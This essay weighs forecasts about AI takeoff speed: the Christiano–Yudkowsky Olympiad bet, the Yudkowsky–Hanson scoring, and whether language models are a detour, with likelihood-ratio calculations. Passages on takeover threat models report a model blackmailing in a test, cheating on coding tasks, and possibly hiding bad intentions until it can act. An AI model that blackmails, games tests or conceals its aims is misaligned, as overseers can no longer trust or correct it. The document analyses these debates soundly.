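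Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the terms of a bet with Yudkowsky on AI performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and what he would conclude from each result. Christiano, who had competed himself, first felt that 2025 was completely out of reach. After looking at old problems and medal thresholds, he raised his estimate to 8% for a gold medal and gave 4% for solving the hardest problem. He thought bronze or silver was more likely, at perhaps 20%. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025.

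He measured the stakes in bits. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08), or 1 bit, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano did. If no AI did, Christiano would gain only log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. Taken literally, these numbers mean that someone who had trusted the two equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much after a gold medal. A commenter thought this far too strong for a question neither man had studied much, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to update less.

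In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 points at the International Math Olympiad, one short of gold, and took up to three days on some problems. On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold level. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei, who said that the model had two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. He also said that OpenAI hadn't used a narrow method designed for the task. Two days later Google DeepMind announced a gold-level result for a version of Gemini, which, like OpenAI's model, solved five of the six problems. The prediction market on the bet resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

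Yudkowsky, who had called GPT-3 shallow, came closer on the gold medal than Christiano, who expected smooth progress from the methods of the day. This makes it hard to divide people into those who overrated language models and those who underrated them. Yudkowsky's forecast fits his view that a shallow mind with enough search might prove hard theorems, but he hadn't specified a language model, and he too thought a gold medal unlikely. Many people gave it better odds. One commenter estimated 30%, and another thought most people working in deep learning would say more than 16%. An early trader bet against it, moving the prediction market from 58% to 40%, and thought this was a good bet.

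Christiano was wrong about the medal but roughly right, up to July 2025, about which problems would remain unsolved. Neither gold-level model solved problem 6, which was in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. In the discussion on the market's page, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he explained that he had mainly worried about a conventional theorem prover getting lucky in a year with easy problems, and had thought a language model very unlikely to solve hard, unusual combinatorics problems. He also admitted that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

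His planned updates are a problem for the detour view. He had written that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depended more on engineering effort and social facts than on a slow, smooth increase in scale. That update is surprisingly large, since he also said that the bet revealed little about deep facts of intelligence. But by his reasoning, a language model's success could be evidence for a fast takeoff, and someone who dismisses language models as a detour has to give up that evidence as well as the evidence against a fast takeoff.

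### Scoring Yudkowsky against Hanson

Yudkowsky and Hanson have both claimed that later events support their views. The most thorough attempt to check is *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), in which the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn searched about 700 pages of their exchanges from 2008 to 2013 for statements that later events could test.

| Yudkowsky's position | Who looked better by 2023, according to 1a3orn |
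|---|---|
| Hand-coding knowledge, as in Cyc, won't work | Yudkowsky, clearly |
| AI will come before computer copies of human brains | Yudkowsky, though both were very unsure |
| AI systems won't easily share what they have learned | Hanson |
| Improvements in one AI project won't help others much | Hanson |
| Algorithms matter far more than computing power | Hanson |
| With the right architecture, human knowledge matters little | Unclear |
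| A few deep insights separate current AI from human level | Probably Hanson, depending on the reading |

The overall verdict was that Hanson did slightly better. His successful predictions came from ordinary economic reasoning. New technologies start out in many incompatible forms and then converge, so he expected AI designs to converge too, which would let improvements spread between projects. He was proved right as the field converged on neural networks and then on Transformers. Yudkowsky had looked at the variety of designs at conferences in 2008 and concluded that any improvement would stay within the project that made it.

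Critics of the scoring say it is too lenient on Hanson. One reader took his praise of Cyc to mean that deep learning couldn't work at all, because every skill would need its own engineering. His prediction about Cyc and ordinary writing supports this reading, and it is a bigger error than a single row of the table suggests. A participant in a separate argument about *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical review of Yudkowsky's record, was amazed that anyone could see a decade of deep learning as strong support for Hanson. Someone else conceded that Hanson had been too keen on Cyc and on separate modules, but defended his general emphasis on computing power and content.

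1a3orn also makes an error about human knowledge, citing the programs that learned StarCraft II and Dota 2 as cases where developers couldn't do without human data. DeepMind's StarCraft program did begin by imitating people, but OpenAI's Dota 2 program learned from self-play, with some help from hand-designed rewards and scripted behaviour. The games are therefore weaker evidence for Hanson's view than 1a3orn suggests. Hanson thought AlphaGo Zero was only slight evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could progress quickly without much content. In *How Different AGI Software*, his reply to Yudkowsky's claims about go, he accepted that a small team sometimes makes a big advance but held that most value comes from many small ones.

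Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021 that he had pointed out to Hanson, during their debate, that humans design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex", which he took as a hint that one architecture could cover many domains. 1a3orn also searched the collected debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and couldn't find the argument, though Yudkowsky may have made it somewhere else. Yudkowsky did say in the debate that an AI able to replace a human biologist would be able to learn many other jobs, but that claim is about the breadth of an AI's abilities rather than the simplicity of its architecture.

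A later reviewer of the scoring compared forecasters with astrologers, who are good at writing things that readers will later interpret as correct. The reviewer suggested that if people know the facts and still argue about whether a prediction came true, it may have been astrology. This applies equally to Hanson and Yudkowsky, and to much of what both sides now quote about language models.

Judging whether Hanson or Yudkowsky was right about human knowledge requires first deciding whether language models are a detour. 1a3orn reasons that Hanson gains some credit if language models matter more for future general intelligence than AlphaGo Zero does, because developers train language models on a large fraction of everything people have written. If AlphaGo Zero is the better guide, Yudkowsky may gain credit instead. Citing this dispute as part of Yudkowsky's record to support the detour view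 would therefore be circular.

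## Whether the reply is fair or moves the goalposts

Moving the goalposts means changing what counts against a claim after seeing the result. No well-known proponent of fast takeoff explicitly predicted before GPT-3 that models trained on text would fall short of general AI, so critics have some reason to be suspicious when proponents now call those models a detour. The suspicion applies less to proponents who don't rely on the detour view to defend fast takeoff.

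### The charge

In *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Asterisk, Clara Collier (2025) calls their thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". She writes that in 2006 Yudkowsky imagined programmers writing AIs by hand, and expected such an AI to end up with alien values because its values would shift as it rapidly improved itself. Companies now train AIs instead, and Yudkowsky and Soares still expect alien values, but on the different grounds that nobody can write values into a trained network.

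She also argues that the most persuasive reason to expect extraordinarily advanced AI is that fairly advanced AI exists and keeps improving. So an author who uses today's models to make superintelligence believable can't easily then say that studying them reveals nothing about it.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a broader accusation. They write that Yudkowsky and Soares neither anticipated language models nor predicted that AI this capable would be so easy to make friendly, yet have always found their theories compatible with the new evidence. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares are either reinterpreting their old claims or made claims vague enough to fit anything, and that either way the theory "only ever explains data after the fact". The three founded Mechanize, a company that sells training environments for AI agents, so they have a commercial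 interest, but readers can easily check the accusation against dated texts.

In 2025 Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a narrower complaint. Yudkowsky had once drawn a chart of intelligence that put a village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, far above a chimpanzee. Many readers took it to mean that AI would go from village idiot to Einstein almost at once. Shlegeris thought this was the most obvious mistake in Yudkowsky's picture of how AI would go, and said that Yudkowsky and his allies had never publicly reckoned with it.

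### What the defenders answer

Shlegeris was responding to a post in which Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". In the discussion, a reader objected that the chart had only been about the vast space above Einstein. Shlegeris accepted this and apologised for being sloppy. Yudkowsky then told him there was no need to take anything back, because Yudkowsky really had been wrong about how long it would take to cover that distance. Although he was accused of moving the goalposts, here he admitted his error even after a reader had defended him.

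Max Harms, who works at MIRI, wrote the longest reply to Collier, *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) (the abbreviation is the book's title). He argues that the book's argument doesn't need fast takeoff. Its fictional AI can't improve itself much until people have already lost control, which is meant to show that the danger doesn't depend on rapid self-improvement. Even if progress is gradual, he says, some AI will be the first able to take over the world, and people will get only one attempt at making it safe. He compares this to deflecting an asteroid, where earlier spaceflight is useful experience but doesn't provide a second try.

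Harms also disputes Collier's history. As he remembers it, the old argument was that nobody knew how to specify the right values, with or without self-improvement. His explanation of why the book spends so long on language models is also very different from the detour view. He says that readers know them, that they show how little anyone understands about what goes on inside an AI, and that they are "genuinely relevant", though nobody can guarantee that they will reach superintelligence.

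Collier conceded in the comments that she had run together several ideas, including fast takeoff and the intelligence explosion, and had chosen the most extreme wording. She stood by her claim that the book's argument needs a radical break between the first truly general AI and everything before it. In the book's story, engineers leave an AI called Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight, and "a new sort of mind begins to think". A defender replied that Sable's abilities come from about three technical advances by human engineers, and that one could list three of similar size between GPT-4 and GPT-5: tool use, reinforcement learning on reasoning, and training on AI-written data. Collier answered that if Sable is only a stronger version of current models, then lessons from the failures of current models should help people contain it.

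I think Collier has the stronger argument on this last point, but it concerns whether people can make AI safe. Harms's answer mostly removes the need for a defence on takeoff speed, because someone who says the danger is the same at any speed has no reason to explain away a smooth curve.

Other participants in the discussion of the chart did defend fast takeoff. One argued that the old debate was about what happens once AI is much more advanced than anything that exists. Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff requires world output to double within four years. Nothing like that has happened, so there has hardly been a chance to observe takeoff. By this argument, nobody has moved the goalposts, because the period the debate was about hasn't begun.

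Some of the old texts do count takeoff from an earlier point. In 2015 Scott Alexander described the hard takeoff that worried Bostrom and others as one in which an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis and begun to build a ring around the sun. In reality, GPT-2 was released in February 2019, and Alpöge and Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis seven years and nine months later, in November 2026. A former MIRI employee in the same discussion remembered the claim similarly, saying that AI would go from doing almost no intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. Yudkowsky did sometimes allow for a longer takeoff. He told Hanson in 2008 that his argument would still hold if it took two years.

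To keep the sharper claim, a defender has to say that today's systems are still on the cow's side of the line, however many theorems they prove. One participant said something close to this. He argued that a language model quickly reaches roughly human level because text by ordinary people is easy to collect, then slows down because text that would teach it to be much smarter is hard to collect. The slow progress from idiot to Einstein would then be a result of imitation, and a real general AI could still progress as quickly as the chart suggested. So once language models can do advanced intellectual work, the reply that takeoff concerns a later stage becomes the view that these models are a detour.

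Another participant denied that there had been any slowdown, since METR's time horizons had risen at least as fast after companies stopped relying mainly on larger pretraining runs. The first man replied that he was instead contrasting a single training run, which takes a model from random weights to roughly human level in months without further ideas from anyone, with later advances, each of which has needed new research by people. That distinction is real, though researchers have been doing a shrinking share of the work.

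### Whether fast takeoff predicts anything about language models

Christiano and Byrnes had argued about the underlying question in 2023, in the comments on a short post by Christiano. Christiano wanted to measure the dispute by how much general AI systems earn per year before growth becomes explosive. If takeoff is slow, they should earn tens of trillions of dollars. If it is fast, they will earn less, but proponents don't say how much less. Christiano assumed a range from $10 million, which might fit a project run by ten people in a basement, to $10 trillion, and spread the probability evenly over the six factors of ten in between.

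He guessed that large general models would earn about $1 billion in 2023. That is two of the six factors of ten above $10 million, so if the fast takeoff view were right, there was a one in three chance that takeoff would already have happened. It hadn't, which had a probability of two thirds under fast takeoff and 1 under slow takeoff, so the odds shift by a factor of 3/2 towards slow. The factor rises to 2 at $10 billion a year, which revenue has since far exceeded, and would be 3 at $100 billion.

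Christiano admitted that by this reasoning only takeoff itself could favour the fast view, and thought such disputes work this way. For example, if Alice says the world will end at noon and Bob says it will end at a random moment before noon, each minute that passes without the world ending is evidence for Alice's view over Bob's.

Byrnes refused the bet that Christiano had written for him. He didn't regard language models as an early form of general AI, so in his view, asking what fast takeoff implied about their revenue was like asking what conservation of energy implies about the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The law doesn't imply any particular half-life, or that every half-life is equally likely. A physicist who wants to know the half-life uses other knowledge, and nobody considers that a flaw in the law.

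Christiano answered that takeoff speed isn't so easy to separate from the rest of the world. If software transforms the economy first, the world will have had a slow takeoff, even if Byrnes doesn't count that software as general AI. So anyone who predicts a fast takeoff is also predicting that such software won't have that much effect. The one exception Christiano saw was someone who expects the new kind of AI within a few years, before language models have time to transform the economy.

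Byrnes granted much of this. But he expected that AI would have to be importantly different from the language models of the day to change the world as much as the industrial revolution had. He thought the impact of language models might level off at about that of the internet or the car, which would be enormous by everyday standards but wouldn't change how people should prepare for general AI. Christiano asked what principle would allow a trillion dollars of impact but rule out ten trillion.

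They also disagreed about how surprising the first billion dollars was. Byrnes thought it should always have been obvious that ordinary AI could earn that much, since translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry and tourists were already using a bad automatic translator in the 1990s. He said the controversial prediction was $100 trillion, which nobody had tested. Christiano didn't think it had been obvious that a system trained to imitate people would handle customer support or write useful code. He suspected that someone "shameless enough" could go on calling each new ability "not real strong cognition" forever.

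The tritium analogy seems right about fast takeoff on its own, which doesn't predict what unrelated software will earn, just as conservation of energy doesn't predict half-lives. But the detour view is about language models, and as Byrnes's own answers show, the two views together predict that language models will stop short of doing what the later AI does. Each year in which language models do more of it counts somewhat against the combination, even if no single year refutes it.

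Byrnes and Christiano also disagree about when takeoff starts. Byrnes measures it from when people widely know how general AI can work, and expects it to take less than two years from there. Under that definition, language models could double the world economy first and the takeoff that followed would still be fast. Christiano cares about what the world looks like when the powerful system arrives, because a world already full of capable AI would be better prepared. Both concerns are sensible, but a forecast of fast takeoff in Byrnes's sense doesn't rebut a prediction of slow takeoff in Christiano's.

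### How much protection the reply provides

A simple calculation shows what the detour view can do for a believer in fast takeoff. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose that if language models are on the path to the AI that takes off, smooth progress is four times as likely under slow takeoff as under fast. If they are off the path, smooth progress is equally likely either way. Let d be the probability that they are off the path. Then, if d doesn't depend on takeoff speed and smooth progress under slow takeoff is equally likely on and off the path, the evidence multiplies the odds of a fast takeoff by

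likelihood ratio = d + (1 − d)/4

| Probability d that language models are off the path | Likelihood ratio for fast takeoff | A 50% belief in fast takeoff becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 38% |
| 0.1 | 0.325 | 25% |

Someone who is 90% sure of the detour view can watch years of smooth progress in language models and be right to stay almost as confident in fast takeoff as before. But that 90% has to come from evidence about language models, not from their belief in fast takeoff or their wish to keep it. Someone who is undecided about the detour view should become considerably less confident in fast takeoff after seeing the same progress.

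Real estimates give a similar result. A critic of Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* thought that the massive investment in AI favoured a slower takeoff by about 2 to 1, because people who expected a slower takeoff had predicted the investment, which wasn't part of the basement scenario. He also gave a 65% chance that if general AI arrives before 2035, language models will have been the main route to it. With d at the remaining 0.35, the formula gives 0.51, or almost exactly 2 to 1. He didn't use this formula, so the match is partly luck.

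Evidence also changes d. Suppose someone starts with d at 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1 that language models are off the path. Then coding agents begin to work, which is three times as likely if the models are on the path as if they are off it. The odds fall to 3 to 1, d falls to 0.75 and the ratio falls to about 0.81. Another surprise of the same strength, such as the mathematics of autumn 2026, would bring d down to 0.5. One should not count the same progress twice, once as a smooth curve and again as a new ability, but the two are partly separate, because a model could improve smoothly for years at tasks unrelated to agency.

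The calculation favors the detour view in one respect, because it treats d, the probability that language models are off the path, as independent of takeoff speed. Byrnes expects a fast takeoff largely because he expects a new kind of AI, so for him the two are closely linked. Suppose someone gives fast takeoff an 80% chance if language models are off the path and 20% if they are on it. Lowering d from 0.9 to 0.5 then lowers the overall probability of fast takeoff from 74% to 50%, even without treating the smooth curve as evidence.

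### When it is fair to reclassify

Scientists often reclassify things, and sometimes this rescues a theory that deserves it. A reclassification is more likely to be fair, rather than an excuse, if its proponents made it early, had reasons for it apart from saving the prediction, said what would prove it wrong, and apply it to convenient and inconvenient evidence alike.

The timing is fairly favorable to Byrnes. His doubts date from within two months of GPT-3's release, so he reclassified language models after the first impressive one but before almost all of the progress that people now cite against him. Anyone who adopted the view in 2025, after coding agents had begun to work, can't use the same defense.

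He also has reasons that don't depend on takeoff. His argument about continual learning would be just as interesting to someone who expected a slow takeoff, and Sutton and LeCun reject language models without predicting a fast one. Another reason came up in the discussion of Yudkowsky's chart. A person improves far more from playing a thousand games of chess or go than an AI does, and one participant suggested that models make up for mediocre intelligence with enormous knowledge. If so, they could match people across many fields and still lack the ability to learn quickly.

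That argument is weaker than it looks, because hardly anyone has tried to make game-playing programs learn from few games. The programs can easily generate games by playing themselves, so developers let them play millions. Their networks are also small, and larger networks tend to learn more from each example. The participant who made this objection estimated that the networks are about a hundredth the size of a language model, which is itself ten to a hundred times smaller than a brain. Still, researchers can investigate a claim about how efficiently systems learn, whatever it implies about takeoff.

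The weakest part of the detour view is its account of what would prove it wrong. In the 2023 exchange, Byrnes spent much of a week working out where language models would level off, but he withheld most of the details, along with the architectural limits he thought would cause the plateau. Worry about speeding up AI is an honourable reason to withhold such details, but others can't score the predictions he didn't share. He did say publicly that he expected the models mainly to assist smart people rather than replace them, and added that he could be totally wrong.

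Yudkowsky's general answer to such complaints is that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps along the way. This is sometimes true. We can predict that a ball will reach the bottom of a rocky slope without being able to predict its bounces. But we trust that prediction because we have seen many balls roll down slopes, and we have no similar experience of takeoffs.

Another defender argued that if one view makes no testable predictions against a rival, the rival makes none against it either. People in a burning house who warn that the fire will kill the dog disagree in testable ways with those who say the fire will go out. Others agree that the fire will grow but think the dog will somehow survive, and neither they nor the people giving the warning make distinct predictions against each other. Similarly, people who warned about AI made testable claims against those who thought general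 AI was a century away. A critic replied with three theories about the sky: that it is green, that it isn't green, and that it might be either. The first two can be refuted whoever holds them, but nothing could refute the third. Fast takeoff combined with an unspecified limit on language models is uncomfortably like the third.

A defender can fix that by saying what the limit is. *A Bear Case*, a forecast written before GPT-5 came out, predicts how language models will stall. It says that reinforcement learning "will not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification", that longer reasoning might help by a fixed amount, and that there would be no runaway self-improvement in fields where nobody can easily check the work. It also expected the same training to make the models reliable tools. These claims could prove false, and the evidence so far is mixed. Agents are still much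 weaker where the work needs judgement, as the forecast implies, but METR has seen them improve even at designing tests, work that a program can't mark.

### Counting the evidence evenly

If good behaviour by language models is weak evidence about future AI because the models only imitate people, then bad behaviour should be weak evidence too. Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of counting only the bad behaviour. In the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 in a test, cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and antisemitic posts by xAI's Grok, and say the list looks just like what a theory of alien drives predicts. When the models are friendly, Yudkowsky and Soares call them "noisy sources of evidence", on the grounds that developers trained them on human text and then trained them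 to sound friendly.

The difference in treatment is partly justified. If a company trains a model to be polite, it will nearly always be polite whether its intentions are good or bad, so one polite answer reveals almost nothing about them. Suppose a model with good intentions is polite 99% of the time and one with bad intentions 97%. A rude answer then favours bad intentions by 3 to 1, while a polite answer favours good ones by only 1.02 to 1. If the answers are independent, 99 polite ones and one rude one together favour good intentions by about 2.5 to 1. They aren't independent, since they all come from the same training, and a model waiting for a chance to act on bad intentions would stay polite until then. Even so, many polite answers together are some evidence of good intentions, so anyone who counts the exceptions has to count the polite answers too, at some discount.

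Barnett and colleagues also say that every item on the list is recognisably human, which would make the list evidence for imitation. That's plausible for antisemitism and flattery, but less so for cheating on tests. Models probably learned much of that from being rewarded when the tests passed. If so, the cheating is an early sign of the consequentialism that Byrnes worries about. It also suggests that language models can acquire it, which counts against the view that they are the wrong kind of system.

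Yudkowsky is more even-handed about capabilities. He accepted that the slow passage from idiot to Einstein counted against him, and in his 2021 conversation with Ngo he accepted GPT-3 as some evidence for a view close to Christiano's. He also counts the Olympiad gold medals in his favor. Someone who held the detour view strictly would have to disregard all three results, so by this standard he is treating language models as relevant to the argument about takeoff, which is consistent with the 2025 book.

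Byrnes applies the detour view more consistently. He told Christiano that if language models did become part of a general AI, the usual discussions of how to align them would be mostly irrelevant, and the behaviour of chatbots neither reassures nor alarms him much. His critics need to be consistent too, so anyone who counts smooth progress in language models as evidence against a fast takeoff should count a sudden jump in those models as evidence for one, as Christiano had promised to do with the Olympiad.

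### What a new paradigm would inherit

The calculation so far assumes that if language models are off the path, their progress carries no information about takeoff. Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, gives reasons to doubt this. He is mainly answering people who conclude that general AI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm, but his argument also applies to people who conclude from the same premise that it will arrive suddenly.

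He begins with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb according to which something that has lasted for a given time will probably last about as long again. If the last breakthrough came a years ago, the chance that the next comparable one arrives within t years is

chance = t / (a + t)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so there is an even chance of something as important within nine years and a 25% chance within three. There is a 25% chance of a change as deep as the rise of deep learning, which he dates to 2010, within about five years. The rule is crude, and he thinks such changes will probably come sooner because there are now many more researchers and AI is beginning to help them.

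Byrnes could accept all of that, since he expects a new kind of AI within 5 to 25 years. The second half of the essay is a bigger problem for him. Alexander says that companies spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and that they won't have to do it again because the data centres already exist. He also expects companies to stay with language models for as long as larger ones keep getting better. If that stops, he thinks they will spend a few months trying existing alternatives, and progress will resume from about where language models left off and at about the same rate.

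A reader objected that companies in a race are surely looking for alternatives already, and gave the example of the start-up run by Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI. If the reader is right, a replacement might arrive before language models stall, which would make the transition even smoother. It might also come, as Byrnes expects, from people who don't need a big company's data centre.

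The two things a new paradigm would inherit from language models would affect takeoff in opposite ways. If it inherits their position, because nobody adopts it until it is about as good as they are, takeoff starts from a level of capability that the world has had time to get used to. If it inherits their chips, takeoff could be faster than anything in the history of language models, because the years of building would already be over. "At the same rate" holds only if chips, money and researchers set the rate. Byrnes thinks a much better algorithm would set it, and that nearly all the work on that algorithm would be finished before anyone noticed.

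Both possibilities fit into the formula if r stands for the likelihood ratio when language models are off the path:

likelihood ratio = d × r + (1 − d)/4

With d at 0.9 and r at 1, the ratio was 0.925. If new paradigms tend to carry on at the old pace, r might be 0.8, and the ratio falls to about 0.75. If the main effect of the language-model years is a huge stock of chips that a better algorithm could use, r might be 1.2, and the ratio rises to about 1.1, which makes the same years of progress slight evidence for a fast takeoff. Someone who is 90% sure that language models are a detour still has to estimate r, which depends on how much computing power the first working version of the new AI needs and how good it is when people first notice it.
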